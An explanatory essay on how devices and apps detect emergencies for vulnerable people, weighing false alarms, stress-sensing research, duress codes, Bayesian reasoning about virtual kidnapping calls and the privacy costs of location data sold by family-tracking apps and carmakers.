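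In Summit County, Colorado, which has several ski resorts, dispatchers received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January (Denver Gazette, *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*). The business magazine Entrepreneur reported 185 false calls in a single January week, twice the centre's normal total for all calls. Nearby Pitkin County received 15 to 20 automated calls a day, according to the Colorado radio station KUNC (2023), and none had been a real emergency on the slopes (iMore, *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing*). In Ohio, a roller coaster set off 12 emergency calls in three weeks (University of Cincinnati, 2022).

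Dispatchers answer calls in the order they arrive, so one of these calls from a skier's phone can delay answering someone who is having a heart attack. When dispatchers call back, the skier often doesn't answer, because they are still skiing with the phone inside their jacket. Summit County then sends the ski patrol to the phone's coordinates.

The counts all date from the feature's first months, and Apple told Entrepreneur that software updates had reduced mistaken detections, so the counts don't show how often it goes wrong today. They still show that a detector's false alarm rate depends on what its users are doing. The sensors in the skiers' phones correctly measured a jolt, but the software wrongly treated it as a sign that the skiers were hurt, when most skiers who fall are fine.

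### Missed check-ins

A check-in system instead relies on the user to confirm regularly that she is all right, and raises the alarm when she doesn't. In January 2026, "Are You Dead?", a Chinese check-in app for people who live alone, reached the top of Apple's paid chart in China. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Viral New App Is a Safety Tool Called 'Are You Dead?'* (2026), users name their emergency contacts and press a button every day. If they miss two days in a row, the app emails those contacts. The developers later renamed the domestic version Demumu, the name they used internationally.

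Waiting for a second missed day prevents most false alarms. Someone who forgets one day in 20, at random, would alarm her family about every three weeks if a single miss were enough, but only about once in 14 months if it took two in a row. Real misses aren't random, since a holiday or a broken phone can cause several in a row, but waiting for the second day still helps.

The drawback is that the alert comes late. If the app counts calendar days, a woman who presses the button at 8 a.m. on Monday and has a stroke at 9 a.m. will miss Tuesday and Wednesday. The email goes out 63 hours after the stroke, and then somebody has to read it. If Nancy Guthrie had used such an app on the Saturday she disappeared, it would have emailed her family at the end of Monday, about 36 hours after they found her gone. The app is therefore a poor way to save a life, though it can ensure that somebody eventually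 learns of a death.

Timed check-ins are faster because the user chooses the deadline. On an iPhone, a woman walking home can start a Check In with a friend and enter her destination. If she stops making progress, the phone prompts her to confirm that she is all right, and if she doesn't respond, it sends the friend her location. Google's Personal Safety app has a similar timer. These tools cover only the journeys the user already considers risky, because she has to start them herself.

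### Sensors in the home

An older person who lives alone can also have sensors installed that work without a button, an arrangement usually called telecare. *Telecare Service Use in Northern Ireland* describes typical sensors, which detect smoke, a running tap, an open front door or a fall, and alert staff at a response centre. Other systems learn a person's routine and flag departures from it. For example, a bed sensor may show that someone who normally gets up at seven is still in bed at ten. Relatives can use electricity readings in the same way. These methods need no effort from the person, but their alarms depend on how regular her routine is.

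Two large randomised trials in England tested whether telecare improves people's lives. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) analyses the larger one, which recruited 2,600 people with social care needs through 217 doctors' practices. Patients at half the practices received a base unit, a pendant alarm and other devices, about four each on average. The others received their usual care, which could include a pendant alarm.

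After 12 months, 46.8% of the telecare group and 49.2% of the comparison group had been in hospital, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups also had almost identical rates of death (8.7% and 8.9%) and of moves into care homes. These outcomes could miss a benefit, because a sensor alert could have led to someone being found on the bathroom floor hours earlier without changing whether she went to hospital. But earlier rescue should shorten hospital stays, and there was no sign of that either. However, only 23% of the telecare group had a fall detector.

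Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare*, studied 495 people with dementia. Half were meant to receive every device that an assessment recommended, though installers often departed from the recommendations. The rest could have only smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm. The full package did not significantly delay the move into a care home.

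People with the full package rated their quality of life lower than the comparison group did, a loss equivalent to about 38 days of full health over two years, though their carers' ratings showed no such difference. Twelve of them moved into care because of safety concerns, compared with four in the comparison group. The sensors may have revealed dangers that families hadn't known about, but the difference may also be due to chance, because the numbers are small and the researchers compared many reasons for moving. Fewer people with the full package moved because of wandering (5 compared with 13), which could also be chance.

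These trials come close to comparing active and passive methods directly, because many people in the comparison groups had a button to press. Adding automatic sensors to the button produced no clear benefit. A better passive system might do more, since neither trial tested the newest detectors, and the devices that Steventon and colleagues list do not include electricity or appliance monitors. But the first generation also looked plausible, so a benefit from newer systems can't be assumed.

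### Check-ins and sensors compared

| System | Delay before anyone knows | What it misses | Effort | Data collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check-in with two misses | One to three days | Any emergency in which she can still press the button | One press a day | Almost none |
| Timed check-in | Until the deadline she set | Anything outside the journeys she covers | Setting it each time | Location, shared if she doesn't answer |
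| Fall detection on a watch | About a minute | Gentle falls, illness without a fall, and any time the watch is on its charger | Wearing and charging the watch | Constant motion readings, plus location when it calls |
| Home sensors | Minutes for smoke, hours for a broken routine | Anything away from home | None after installation | A continuing record of daily life |

Passive systems are quicker and require less effort from the person, which matters most for someone who would forget to check in. However, they raise more false alarms and collect more data. For example, a bed sensor that can detect a stroke at 7 a.m. also records when the person stays up late.

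The best arrangement for accidents is probably a passive sensor that triggers a question to the wearer, as on the watch. The sensor keeps the delay short, the question removes most of the false alarms, and nobody has to see any data until the wearer fails to answer. A daily check-in is a sensible backup because it also covers illnesses without a fall and failures of the watch.

### Can a device detect fear?

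A captive forced to use her own phone passes every identity check, because the finger, face and typing rhythm are all hers. But her feelings have changed, so some security researchers have tried to measure fear, mostly through sweat.

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for effort or danger, controls the sweat glands, so a weak current between two electrodes on the skin can detect a fright within seconds. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) reports that skin conductance tracks stress closely under standard laboratory conditions.

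In 2010, Gupta and Gao's *Fighting Coercion Attacks in Key Generation using Skin Conductance* proposed a lock that would not open for a frightened owner. The system computes a cryptographic key, a secret number that unlocks a door or file, from the owner's voice and skin conductance. If she is stressed, her skin conductance changes and the system generates the wrong key.

Researchers tested the idea on 39 students. In one experiment, the students watched a horror film while the sound of a supposed heartbeat sped up. In the other, they typed sentences after a warning that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer and destroy the data. The computer was set to crash after three minutes whatever they did, and a researcher then came in and accused them of pressing the key. Some kept apologising, and some confessed.

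The accusation frightened people more reliably than the film. Using skin conductance alone, the system at its best reported setting let through 3.2% of the stressed attempts and refused 2.2% of the calm ones. These figures probably overstate its accuracy. The calm recordings always came before the stressed ones in the same sitting, so any slow drift in the readings would have looked like stress. The students also kept their hand still in a quiet, air-conditioned office. Gupta and Gao did not test people who were angry, sad or happy, and they expected the system to refuse them more often.

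A second study, *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting* (Gupta, Ding and Gao, 2012), examined people under pressure to give up someone else's secret. A researcher gave each of 29 students the password to her laptop. A colleague posing as a rude classmate later demanded the password and threatened to complain to a professor. Four students gave in, and 86% said afterwards that they had felt nervous. The error rates were similar, with 3.1% of the stressed readings passing as calm and 1.7% of the calm ones failing.

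Ethics committees rightly forbid experiments that closely resemble a kidnapping, so nobody knows how well a system that detects fear from device signals would work on a real victim. Stronger fear might be easier to detect. But a real victim might also have run upstairs, been ill for days, or sat in the same room for a week, any of which could make the signals harder to interpret.

### Why fear, exercise and illness look alike

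A sensor on the skin detects the body's response but not its cause. Exercise, fear and some illnesses all activate the sympathetic nervous system. A fever raises the pulse, and low blood sugar makes people sweat and tremble.

Bosch (2026), in *Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals*, measured how far the responses overlap. Nineteen people sat, walked and cycled, each once calmly and once under stress. For the stress, they had to remember a running list of numbers for a cash bonus while the experimenter frowned and tutted at their mistakes. Heart rate followed the exercise and showed no reliable response to the stress. Skin conductance rose with both, as these averages show (higher means more sweat):

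| | Sitting | Walking | Cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3.38 | 4.86 | 5.42 |
| Stressed | 4.44 | 5.46 | 6.59 |

Calm people who were walking sweated more than stressed people who were sitting. Stress raised sweat readings by a similar amount whatever the person was doing, so software that also measured movement could in principle subtract the effect of exercise. But it would need to be calibrated to each wearer, because readings varied much more between people than they did with stress.

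Failing to detect distress is just as worrying as a false alarm. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol*, Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues (2026) put six adults through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic. The participants' average heart rate rose from 68 to 97 beats per minute, compared with 176 during hard cycling. Software that used only the worn sensors mistook half of the stress samples for rest. Adding cortisol, a stress hormone measured in saliva, raised the share it recognised to 83%. The study was very small, and cortisol peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the stress began. Someone being held captive also probably couldn't provide saliva samples.

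Ordinary watches do no better in daily life. In a study by Siepe, Fried and colleagues, 781 students wore Garmin watches for three months and regularly reported how they felt. For most of them, the watch's stress readings did not match their own reports, according to the University of Marburg (2025). One reason, Fried says in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), is that a faster heartbeat can mean fear, but also excitement or sexual arousal. Alerting a father each time his daughter's heartbeat quickened would therefore expose much of her private life while giving him very little information about her safety.

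Some projects are still pursuing the idea, including Bindi, a wearable system that a Spanish team is developing. It is meant to detect danger to women and connect them with people who can protect them. *WEMAC* (2022) describes the project's dataset, which contains speech, heartbeat and other bodily signals from 47 women who watched emotional films in a virtual-reality headset. This is a reasonable way to collect examples of fear, but because the fear came from films, the data can't show whether the system would distinguish an assault from a frightening film.

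### Duress codes

A duress code is a covert signal that its user sends on purpose. An alarm panel may accept a second PIN that switches off the siren as usual but silently alerts the police. A family can agree on a harmless phrase, such as a question about a dog they don't have, that means "I'm being forced to say this". Exercise and illness can't trigger a duress code, so it is far better evidence of threat than a racing pulse.

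Gupta and Gao consider their lock much more secure than duress codes, because a frightened owner can't open it even if she wants to. That makes sense for a bank vault, since robbers who know that threats don't work have no reason to threaten the manager. But the lock protects the vault better than the person. Gupta and Gao assume that every attacker knows how the lock works, and warn that otherwise the user could be in danger. A kidnapper who doesn't know may think his captive is refusing to cooperate. A duress code gives him what he asked for, so he has no reason to punish her.

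*A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) repeats the optimistic argument that logins based on vital signs resist coercion because stress would alter the signals. Bosch's and Kaya's results make that hard to accept outside a laboratory.

A duress code works only if the family agreed on it beforehand, the captive remembers it while terrified, and the kidnapper lets her communicate. He must also not know the code, and he probably does if he lives with her. Her family therefore can't conclude that she is free just because she didn't use it.

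Duress signals would still improve a check-in. The button in "Are You Dead?" is the easiest of the device signals discussed here for a kidnapper to produce, since he only has to make the victim press it once a day. A second button that looked the same to him but warned the victim's contacts would take almost no work to add and would collect no further data.

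## How much should a signal change a family's mind?

A signal that falls short of proof can still be worth something, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. It starts from the base rate, which is how common an event is before anyone considers the signals in the particular case. If 95% of ransom calls are hoaxes, the odds are 19 to 1 that a new one is a hoax. The family then multiplies those odds by the signal's likelihood ratio, which here compares how probable the signal is in a hoax and in a real abduction. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the general form:

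odds after the signal = likelihood ratio × odds before it

To turn odds into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of the two, so 19 to 1 is 19/20, or 95%.

### A ransom call at work

A mother gets a call on a weekday afternoon from a man who says he has her daughter. She opens the shared map on her own phone. The calculation needs three inputs, all of them assumptions:

- 95% of such calls are hoaxes.
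- In a hoax, she would see her daughter's phone in use at the daughter's workplace 90% of the time.
- In a real abduction, she would see the same thing 5% of the time, perhaps because a colleague had picked up the phone.

Otherwise she can't reach the phone at all. In 2,000 such calls, this is what mothers would find:

| What the mother finds | Hoaxes | Real abductions | Chance of a hoax |
|---|---|---|---|
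| Before she looks | 1,900 | 100 | 95% |
| Phone in use at work | 1,710 | 5 | 99.7% |
| No contact with the phone | 190 | 95 | 67% |

Seeing the phone has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18, which raises the odds of a hoax from 19 to 1 to 342 to 1. Failing to reach it has a ratio of 10/95, about 0.105, which lowers the odds to 2 to 1. A hoax is still the likelier explanation, even though failing to reach the phone is nine and a half times as common in a real abduction as in a hoax. Ignoring the call would still be unsafe, because a one in three chance of a real abduction is plenty of reason to ring the police.

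### How often is a ransom call a hoax?

The best figures come from Los Angeles. Jablon (2017), in *Authorities warn virtual kidnapping scams are on the rise*, writes that the city's police had received more than 250 reports of virtual kidnapping in two years, against 10 to 15 real ransom kidnappings a year. Hoaxes made up about 89% to 93% of the total. Many victims never report a hoax, and if the police heard about only half of the hoaxes, the share would be 94% to 96%. So 95% is a reasonable assumption for the hoax share in Los Angeles at that time.

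Virtual kidnapping hoaxes have probably become more common. In Costa Rica, complaints rose from eight in the first five months of 2025 to 58 in the same months of 2026 (The Tico Times, *Costa Rica's OIJ Warns of Surge in Virtual Kidnapping Scams*, 2026). Guatemala's kidnapping prosecutors logged 157 complaints in 2024, 345 in 2025 and 183 by 5 May 2026 (The Tico Times, *Guatemala Reports Sharp Increase in Virtual Kidnappings*, 2026). Some of the increase may come from people reporting more.

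The share must be lower where real kidnapping is common. Lorimer writes in *The tech offense*, an article for a security consultancy, that traditional kidnapping for ransom still flourishes in long-standing hotspots.

It also depends on who has already looked at the case. *Reporte N° 6. Fenómenos criminales* (Morales Peillard, Castillo Val and colleagues, 2026), written for Chile's public prosecutors, covers 607 kidnapping cases from 2025. The supposed victims had staged only 37 of them (6.1%). This is consistent with the Los Angeles figures because the prosecutors had first removed cases that turned out to be other crimes, probably including telephone hoaxes. A family that has just received a call is in the same position as the Los Angeles callers, because no one has screened its case yet.

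This table keeps the mother's other two assumptions and changes only the base rate:

| Share of ransom calls that are hoaxes | Chance of a hoax if the phone is in use at work | Chance of a hoax if she can't reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86% | 3% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 49% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 67% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 91% |

Even where half of all ransom calls are genuine, seeing the phone leaves a 95% chance that the call is a hoax. How much silence from the phone should worry a family depends almost entirely on the share of ransom calls that are genuine, which most families can only guess.

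### When nobody answers

Silence also means less if the person is often out of reach when nothing is wrong. Horton and Goulding (2026), in *'My heart sank'*, report that a man in Montgomery, Texas, nearly fell for a 3 a.m. ransom call that appeared to come from his mother's number. If a sleeping mother misses 60% of calls at that hour, the likelihood ratio for no answer is 60/95, and the chance of a hoax falls only from 95% to 92%. If the family knows she is on a long flight, silence is equally likely whether or not the call is a hoax, and the chance stays at 95%.

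A family can estimate this by remembering how often she was out of reach at that time of day in the past month.

Scammers still benefit from silence, because it keeps the family from finding out whether the person is safe. Erik Arbuthnot, who led the FBI's work on these scams in Los Angeles, says in Fox News' *FBI warns of virtual kidnapping scams* that the fraud worked only when the person who answered had a daughter "and she was not home". Kushner (2022), in *We Have Your Daughter*, quotes him as seeing about 100 failed calls for each success. The call fails at once if there is no daughter, as happened with a US Forest Service employee, according to AARP. It usually fails if the daughter answers her phone. That is how a Connecticut woman avoided losing $25,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Woman Heard Daughter Sobbing 'Mom' on the Phone* (2026), and how Deborah Del Mastro's ordeal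 ended.

Callers who dial at random don't need to know whose relative is out of reach, since with enough calls they will find such a family. A caller who has read a daughter's posts about her flight can call her family while she is in the air.

The Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds* (2017) describes how Valerie Sobel wired $4,000 to a caller who claimed to have her daughter's finger. Sobel called her daughter for hours but couldn't get through. The daughter was out of reach by chance, and eventually called back, puzzled by the frantic messages.

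Sometimes the hoax itself causes the silence. Kushner describes a father in Princeton who declined his wife's calls because the supposed kidnapper had forbidden him to take calls. His wife had already spoken to their daughter, who was safe at university, but the family now feared for him, and the police worked with his phone company to find him. Kushner also describes a couple on holiday in Tijuana whom a caller persuaded to separate and get rid of their phones. Each then believed that a cartel was holding the other, and both rang relatives for ransom money.

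The Tico Times' *Rising Virtual Kidnapping Scams Target Costa Rica Businesses* (2025) describes the same method there: criminals convince people that they have been kidnapped, then extort money from their families. Police in Ho Chi Minh City counted 77 such "online kidnappings" in 2025, according to VietNamNet (2026). They rescued the victims in 52 cases, and 13 victims escaped and returned on their own within 24 hours. A shared map could show one of these victims alone in a hotel room. Her family would be wrong to conclude that she was safe, because the caller still controlled what she did even though no kidnapper was there.

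When a person really is missing, their phone's silence doesn't help the family judge whether a ransom demand is real. The FBI warns families who post about a missing relative that scammers may contact them with false information. The phone would be silent whether the demand came from a kidnapper or from someone who had read the post, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Nancy Guthrie's family faced this problem with the ransom notes in her case.

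### When someone really holds the phone

The calculation works well against a remote scammer because he can't affect what the mother sees on her own phone. A real kidnapper may be able to, by leaving her daughter's phone at the workplace or making her answer a message. The more often real kidnappers do this, the less the sighting is worth:

| Chance of seeing the phone in use at work in a real abduction | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a hoax |
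|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99.9% |
| 5% | 18 | 99.7% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 97% |
| 90% | 1 | 95% |

In the bottom row, the mother learns nothing from the map. The chance of a hoax is still 95%, but that figure comes entirely from the base rate. If she has other reasons to think the abduction is real, such as a witness who saw her daughter pulled into a car, the chance of a hoax might fall to 10%, and the map would not change it.

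The mother in Princeton seems to have reasoned in much this way. Her daughter answered the phone and said she was safe, but the mother feared that someone was holding a gun to her daughter's head. She asked for a video call, and her daughter looked relaxed. The mother already had good evidence that she was talking to her daughter but still wasn't certain that her daughter was safe, so she asked her to put a friend on. The friend was a good choice because a kidnapper would have had to coerce two people.

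### A daily alarm

The base rate is far lower in routine monitoring, because there has been no ransom call. In this example, a father signs up to a service that monitors his daughter's signals and alerts him when something looks wrong. The assumptions are that an emergency happens on one day in 10,000, that the service detects 95% of emergencies, and that it raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days.

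If there were 100 emergencies in a million days, a service that catches 95% of emergencies and is quiet on 99% of ordinary days would detect 95 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 days. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about one in 106, would be real.

For one father, 10,000 days is 27 years. In that time he would have one emergency and about 100 false alarms, or nearly four false alarms a year. The 1% false alarm rate is also optimistic, since the home system for people with multiple sclerosis raised 0.65 false alarms a day.

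The remedy is to ask her. If a message or call clears 99% of the false alarms, about 100 are left beside the 95 real ones, so about half of the alarms that remain are real. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption changed | Alarms that are real | Real share of alarms left after asking her |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 106 | 49% |
| Service detects every emergency | 1 in 101 | 50% |
| Service detects half of emergencies | 1 in 201 | 33% |
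| False alarm on 0.1% of days | 1 in 12 | 90% |
| False alarm on 10% of days | 1 in 1,054 | 9% |
| Emergency on one day in 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 90% |
| Emergency on one day in 100,000 | 1 in 1,054 | 9% |
| Asking her clears only 90% of false alarms | 1 in 106 | 9% |

Catching more emergencies hardly makes an alarm more believable. Even a detector that caught every emergency would raise the chance that an alarm is real only from one in 106 to one in 101. Cutting false alarms tenfold makes a big difference, and so does watching someone who is ten times as likely to have an emergency. The same service could therefore be sensible for a frail parent who lives alone and nearly useless for a healthy student. With any detector, the father gains most from a quick and reliable way to ask whether the person is safe.

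The calculation assumes that nobody answers "I'm fine" in a real emergency. If a kidnapper with her phone, or a confused patient, did so in one emergency in ten, the share of alarms that are real would barely change, at 46%. But the family would miss between 14 and 15 emergencies in every 100, up from five. A family that looked only at the share of real alarms could therefore overlook the harm from a reply that is easy to fake.

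### What each mistake costs

Whether to act on an alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on the odds. When one alarm in 106 is real, responding is worthwhile if ignoring an emergency would be more than 105 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. A phone call easily meets that condition. Sending the police to her door each time may not, because they would make 105 needless visits for each useful one. If they went only after she failed to answer the phone, they would make about one needless visit for each useful one, which most families and police forces would probably accept.

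There seems to be no published count of how often location sharing or worried relatives lead to needless police visits, and the evidence is anecdotal. Arbuthnot told Kushner that officers responding to virtual kidnappings were "jumping fences" and "breaking down doors" to rescue people who had not been kidnapped. Such visits put officers and residents at risk and take police away from other calls, much as the skiers' phones took up dispatchers' time in Colorado.

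A missing signal also causes harm when a family has become used to location sharing. Before, a father didn't need an explanation when his daughter was out of contact for an afternoon. Once he expects to see her location at any moment, a flat battery leaves him looking for an explanation, and he may be readier to believe a caller who offers one.

False reassurance is rarer in these calculations, but it can do more harm. Investigators found Nancy Guthrie's phone in her house, so a relative checking a shared map at breakfast time would probably have seen it at home, as expected for an 84-year-old at that hour. The phone would have been there whether or not she was, so the likelihood ratio was about 1. A relative who took the map as proof that she was home might well have waited longer to visit.

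Delay matters because many abductions are short. Among Chilean victims in 2025, 44% said their captors held them for less than six hours and about 26% for more than a day, according to Morales Peillard and colleagues. A family that is reassured by the map in the morning and doesn't look again until bedtime could miss a typical abduction entirely.

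## Who else can use the data, and can people refuse to give it?

Detecting an abduction that lasts less than six hours takes a new reading every few minutes, all day, for as long as the family wants monitoring. Nearly all of those readings describe ordinary days, and the father will never look at them. If the service keeps them, they become a detailed history of his daughter's life that is more useful to advertisers, insurers and detectives than to him.

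### How a family map reached the data brokers

Life360 is an app that shows relatives one another's position on a live map, along with how fast they are driving. In December 2021, when it had 33 million users, The Markup's *The Popular Family Safety App Life360 Is Selling Precise Location Data* (2021) reported that the company was selling users' locations to about a dozen data brokers, firms that buy and resell personal information. Life360 earned $693,000 from selling data in 2016. In 2020 it earned $16 million from selling locations, nearly a fifth of its revenue, and another $6 million from a partnership with Arity, a subsidiary of the insurer Allstate.

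Each phone sent its position to Life360's servers, because the map can't work otherwise. Life360 removed names, email addresses and phone numbers, then passed on the coordinates with the phone's advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. A former employee said some buyers could get the data within 20 minutes. Apple and Google couldn't detect the transfer because the data left from Life360's servers, not from the phone. One buyer, X-Mode, has sold location data to the US Department of Defense. Life360's founder, Chris Hulls, said the contracts banned buyers from identifying individuals and company policy barred sales for law enforcement, but he acknowledged it was hard to monitor what buyers did.

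The Markup's *Life360 Says It Will Stop Selling Precise Location Data* (2022) reports that Life360 promised in January 2022 to stop selling precise location data, except to Arity. It would sell the analytics firm Placer.ai only aggregated data, such as how many people drove past a supermarket.

The Capitol Forum's *Life360* (2025) found more than 4,600 lists of Life360 users on sale through LiveRamp, an advertising marketplace. One list was of frequent visitors to bars and another of frequent visitors to Victoria's Secret, where "frequent" meant roughly the top 30% over the past 90 days. Others grouped users by household income or by the age of their children. LiveRamp gives each person a lasting code, so a buyer can combine lists. Life360 replied that it gives LiveRamp no location data, only audiences such as the visitors of a brand. That is a weak defence, because advertisers want coordinates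 mainly to find out who goes where, which the lists already show.

The business has grown since. In August, Life360 (2026) reported about 102.4 million monthly users and $22.0 million in advertising revenue for the quarter, 14% of its total revenue. Life360's *Annual Report 2025* says that location data becomes "more scarce and more valuable as AI advances", and that advertising could one day bring in as much as subscriptions.

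### Driving data and insurance

General Motors sold OnStar to drivers as a service that could, among other things, call an ambulance after a crash. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the United States, alleged that GM had also used it to record drivers' locations, sometimes every three seconds, and every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. GM sold the records to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the resulting reports to set prices and refuse cover. One driver, who had not been told that an insurer would be involved, complained to the company, "When I signed up for this, it was so OnStar could track me."

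The FTC finalized its order against GM in January 2026. It bans the company from giving driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires drivers' express consent for 20 years. In May, the California Attorney General announced a further settlement (*When It Comes to Data Privacy*, 2026). If a court approves it, GM would pay $12.75 million and delete most of the driving data it had kept. GM had made about $20 million nationwide from selling data to the two brokers involved, which is more than the penalty.

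California's investigators concluded that GM's sales of driving data had not raised premiums there, probably because state law forbids insurers to set rates from such data. GM's privacy policy didn't protect drivers, since the company sold the data despite saying that it didn't. The state law seems to have protected them from higher premiums even though they didn't know about the sales.

Allstate faces similar claims. The plaintiffs say that Arity's tracking software was built into Life360, the fuel-price app GasBuddy and other apps, and that Allstate used the data to raise premiums and sold it to other insurers. In March, a judge in Chicago let 35 of their 38 claims proceed, as Stempel reported in *Allstate must face privacy lawsuit over cellphone tracking of drivers* (2026). Allstate says that people opted in after a clear notice. It also argues that the plaintiffs never alleged that it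 captured their own data or that their rates went up.

One claim is that Arity scored people as bad drivers when they were passengers. A phone's data can show that it was in a braking car without showing who was driving. A father who misreads his daughter's location on a map can call her and ask, but a customer may never learn that her premium rose because her insurer misread the data.

Courts have not settled most of these questions. In April a federal judge in Georgia let most of a class action against GM and the two brokers go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026). Texas sued Allstate and Arity over the tracking of 45 million people, but the judge dismissed the claims against both companies because neither is based in Texas, according to MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary, judge says* (2025).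 The state appealed.

### What regulators have done about brokers

The FTC sued Kochava, an Idaho data broker, in August 2022 for selling location data from hundreds of millions of phones and other devices, which could reveal visits to clinics and places of worship. A judge dismissed the first complaint in May 2023 but let an amended one go ahead in February 2024. The case ended in a settlement in May 2026 (Proskauer, *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat*, 2026). The FTC says the settlement allows Kochava to sell or share sensitive location data only if the person has expressly agreed and the data is used to provide a service they asked for.

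The settlement is weaker than the order the FTC obtained against X-Mode in 2024. Two former FTC officials and a former general counsel of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set the two texts side by side in Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*. They write that the new order no longer protects schools and childcare sites, but the text they quote still includes them. The other differences are real:

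| | X-Mode order, 2024 | Kochava order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics, places of worship, schools, domestic violence shelters | Protected | Protected |
| Union offices, prisons, ethnic associations, services for refugees and immigrants | Protected | Not listed |
| Military and federal law enforcement sites | Not listed | Protected |
| Broker's own use of sensitive location data | Banned, with exceptions | Not banned |
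| Keeping data indefinitely | Banned | Not expressly banned |

Their best objection applies to both orders. A stalker can learn a woman's routine from a week of her visits to a coffee shop, without knowing that she visited a shelter. A list of sensitive places therefore protects her only at those places.

Some states have banned the sale of precise location data, with limited exceptions. Maryland was first, followed by Oregon in June 2025 and Virginia and Connecticut in 2026. California lets residents send a single deletion request to more than 575 registered brokers.

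Thieves can get the data despite these rules. In January 2025 hackers stole location records from Gravy Analytics, a broker the FTC had acted against the month before, and posted a sample online. Such records would help a virtual kidnapper, because a history of a daughter's movements would suggest when she is usually out of reach, such as when she is at the gym, at the cinema or on a plane.

### How few locations single a person out

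Location records can single people out even without names, though brokers generally defend their trade by saying the data carries none. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues tested this in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), using 15 months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people in a European country. Each record gave only the nearest phone mast and the hour. Four records chosen at random from a person's history were enough to single out 95% of the people, and two were enough for more than half. Making the records less precise helped surprisingly little.

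Rough arithmetic shows why. Suppose 1,000 of the 1.5 million people are near a particular mast in a particular hour, or one in 1,500. If people moved independently, two such points would match, on average, 1,500,000 ÷ (1,500 × 1,500), or about 0.7 people. But neighbours share masts and commuters share trains, so it takes a few more points to tell them apart.

A record that has been singled out has no name attached, but the locations in it often help identify the phone's owner. A phone is usually at its owner's home overnight and at her work or school on weekday mornings. In July 2021 an American Catholic news outlet used location data from the gay dating app Grindr to out a high-ranking priest, who resigned. According to Wolfie Christl, a researcher quoted by The Markup, an advertising ID is a much better identifier than a name, because it follows the phone from one part of its owner's life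 to another.

Location records can also show which friends' phones were moving alongside the user's, according to Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*. A daughter who agrees to share her location therefore reveals something about whoever walks home with her.

### What movement can disclose without a map

Motion data seems harmless by comparison, and Android apps can read it without asking. *Prayer-Gait-Auth*, published in August 2026, used motion data from phones in 95 people's trouser pockets during Taraweeh, the long evening prayers of Ramadan. Everybody bows, prostrates and sits in the same order, so any differences in the data come from how each person moves.

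The software identified the right person for 96.6% of samples when it had learned from other samples recorded the same night. When it had to learn from other nights, it was right for 80.6% of samples, in a test of the 32 people who had recorded more than one session. Guessing among 95 people would be right about 1% of the time. When the software was used to check a claimed identity, the equal error rate was about 4% with samples from the same night and 7.6% to 7.8% with samples from other nights.

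Some of that success probably comes from the phones, because participants used their own and every motion sensor has small faults. Phones in one mosque should all measure nearly the same strength of gravity, but that reading was enough by itself to identify the right person 60.7% of the time across nights. The researchers rightly treat this as a possible flaw, since a lock that recognises a phone would also open for a thief holding it. But a company that wants to track people can do so by recognising their phones.

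The movements also show that the person is praying. *Prayer-Gait-Auth* cites an experiment on 50 men with smartwatches, in which software distinguished eight activities, including prayer, with 96.4% overall accuracy. Another study told the five daily prayers apart 87% of the time by counting their repeated cycles. A motion record that a family keeps to detect falls could therefore show that the wearer is a Muslim and how regularly he prays, even with location switched off. These results come from research volunteers, and detecting prayer in a month of unlabelled daily life would be harder. Such information has buyers. According to the technology site Motherboard, X-Mode sold location data from Muslim prayer apps to US government contractors working on national security.

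### What the police can obtain

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police used a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time, to get Google records that included Okello Chatrie's location history. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. The court had ruled the same way in 2018 about days or months of records from a phone network. The new ruling covers a few hours of data from a company that makes phone software, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The justices left lower courts to decide whether this warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court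 Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

The ruling shouldn't slow a search for a missing daughter much, because police can generally act without a warrant when someone's life is in danger. The case didn't involve buying data, so a police department that needs a warrant to demand a phone's history may still be able to buy it from a broker. It's an open question whether that purchase counts as a search.

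The Nancy Guthrie case shows that a company may hold doorbell footage without the customer knowing. Investigators first thought there was no video, partly because Guthrie had no subscription, but FBI director Kash Patel later said they had recovered it from "residual data located in backend systems". *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie's smart camera was disconnected* (Riddle and Liedtke, 2026) reports that Google did not immediately answer when asked how that was possible. According to Google's privacy policy, a camera may send footage without any visible sign that it is doing so.

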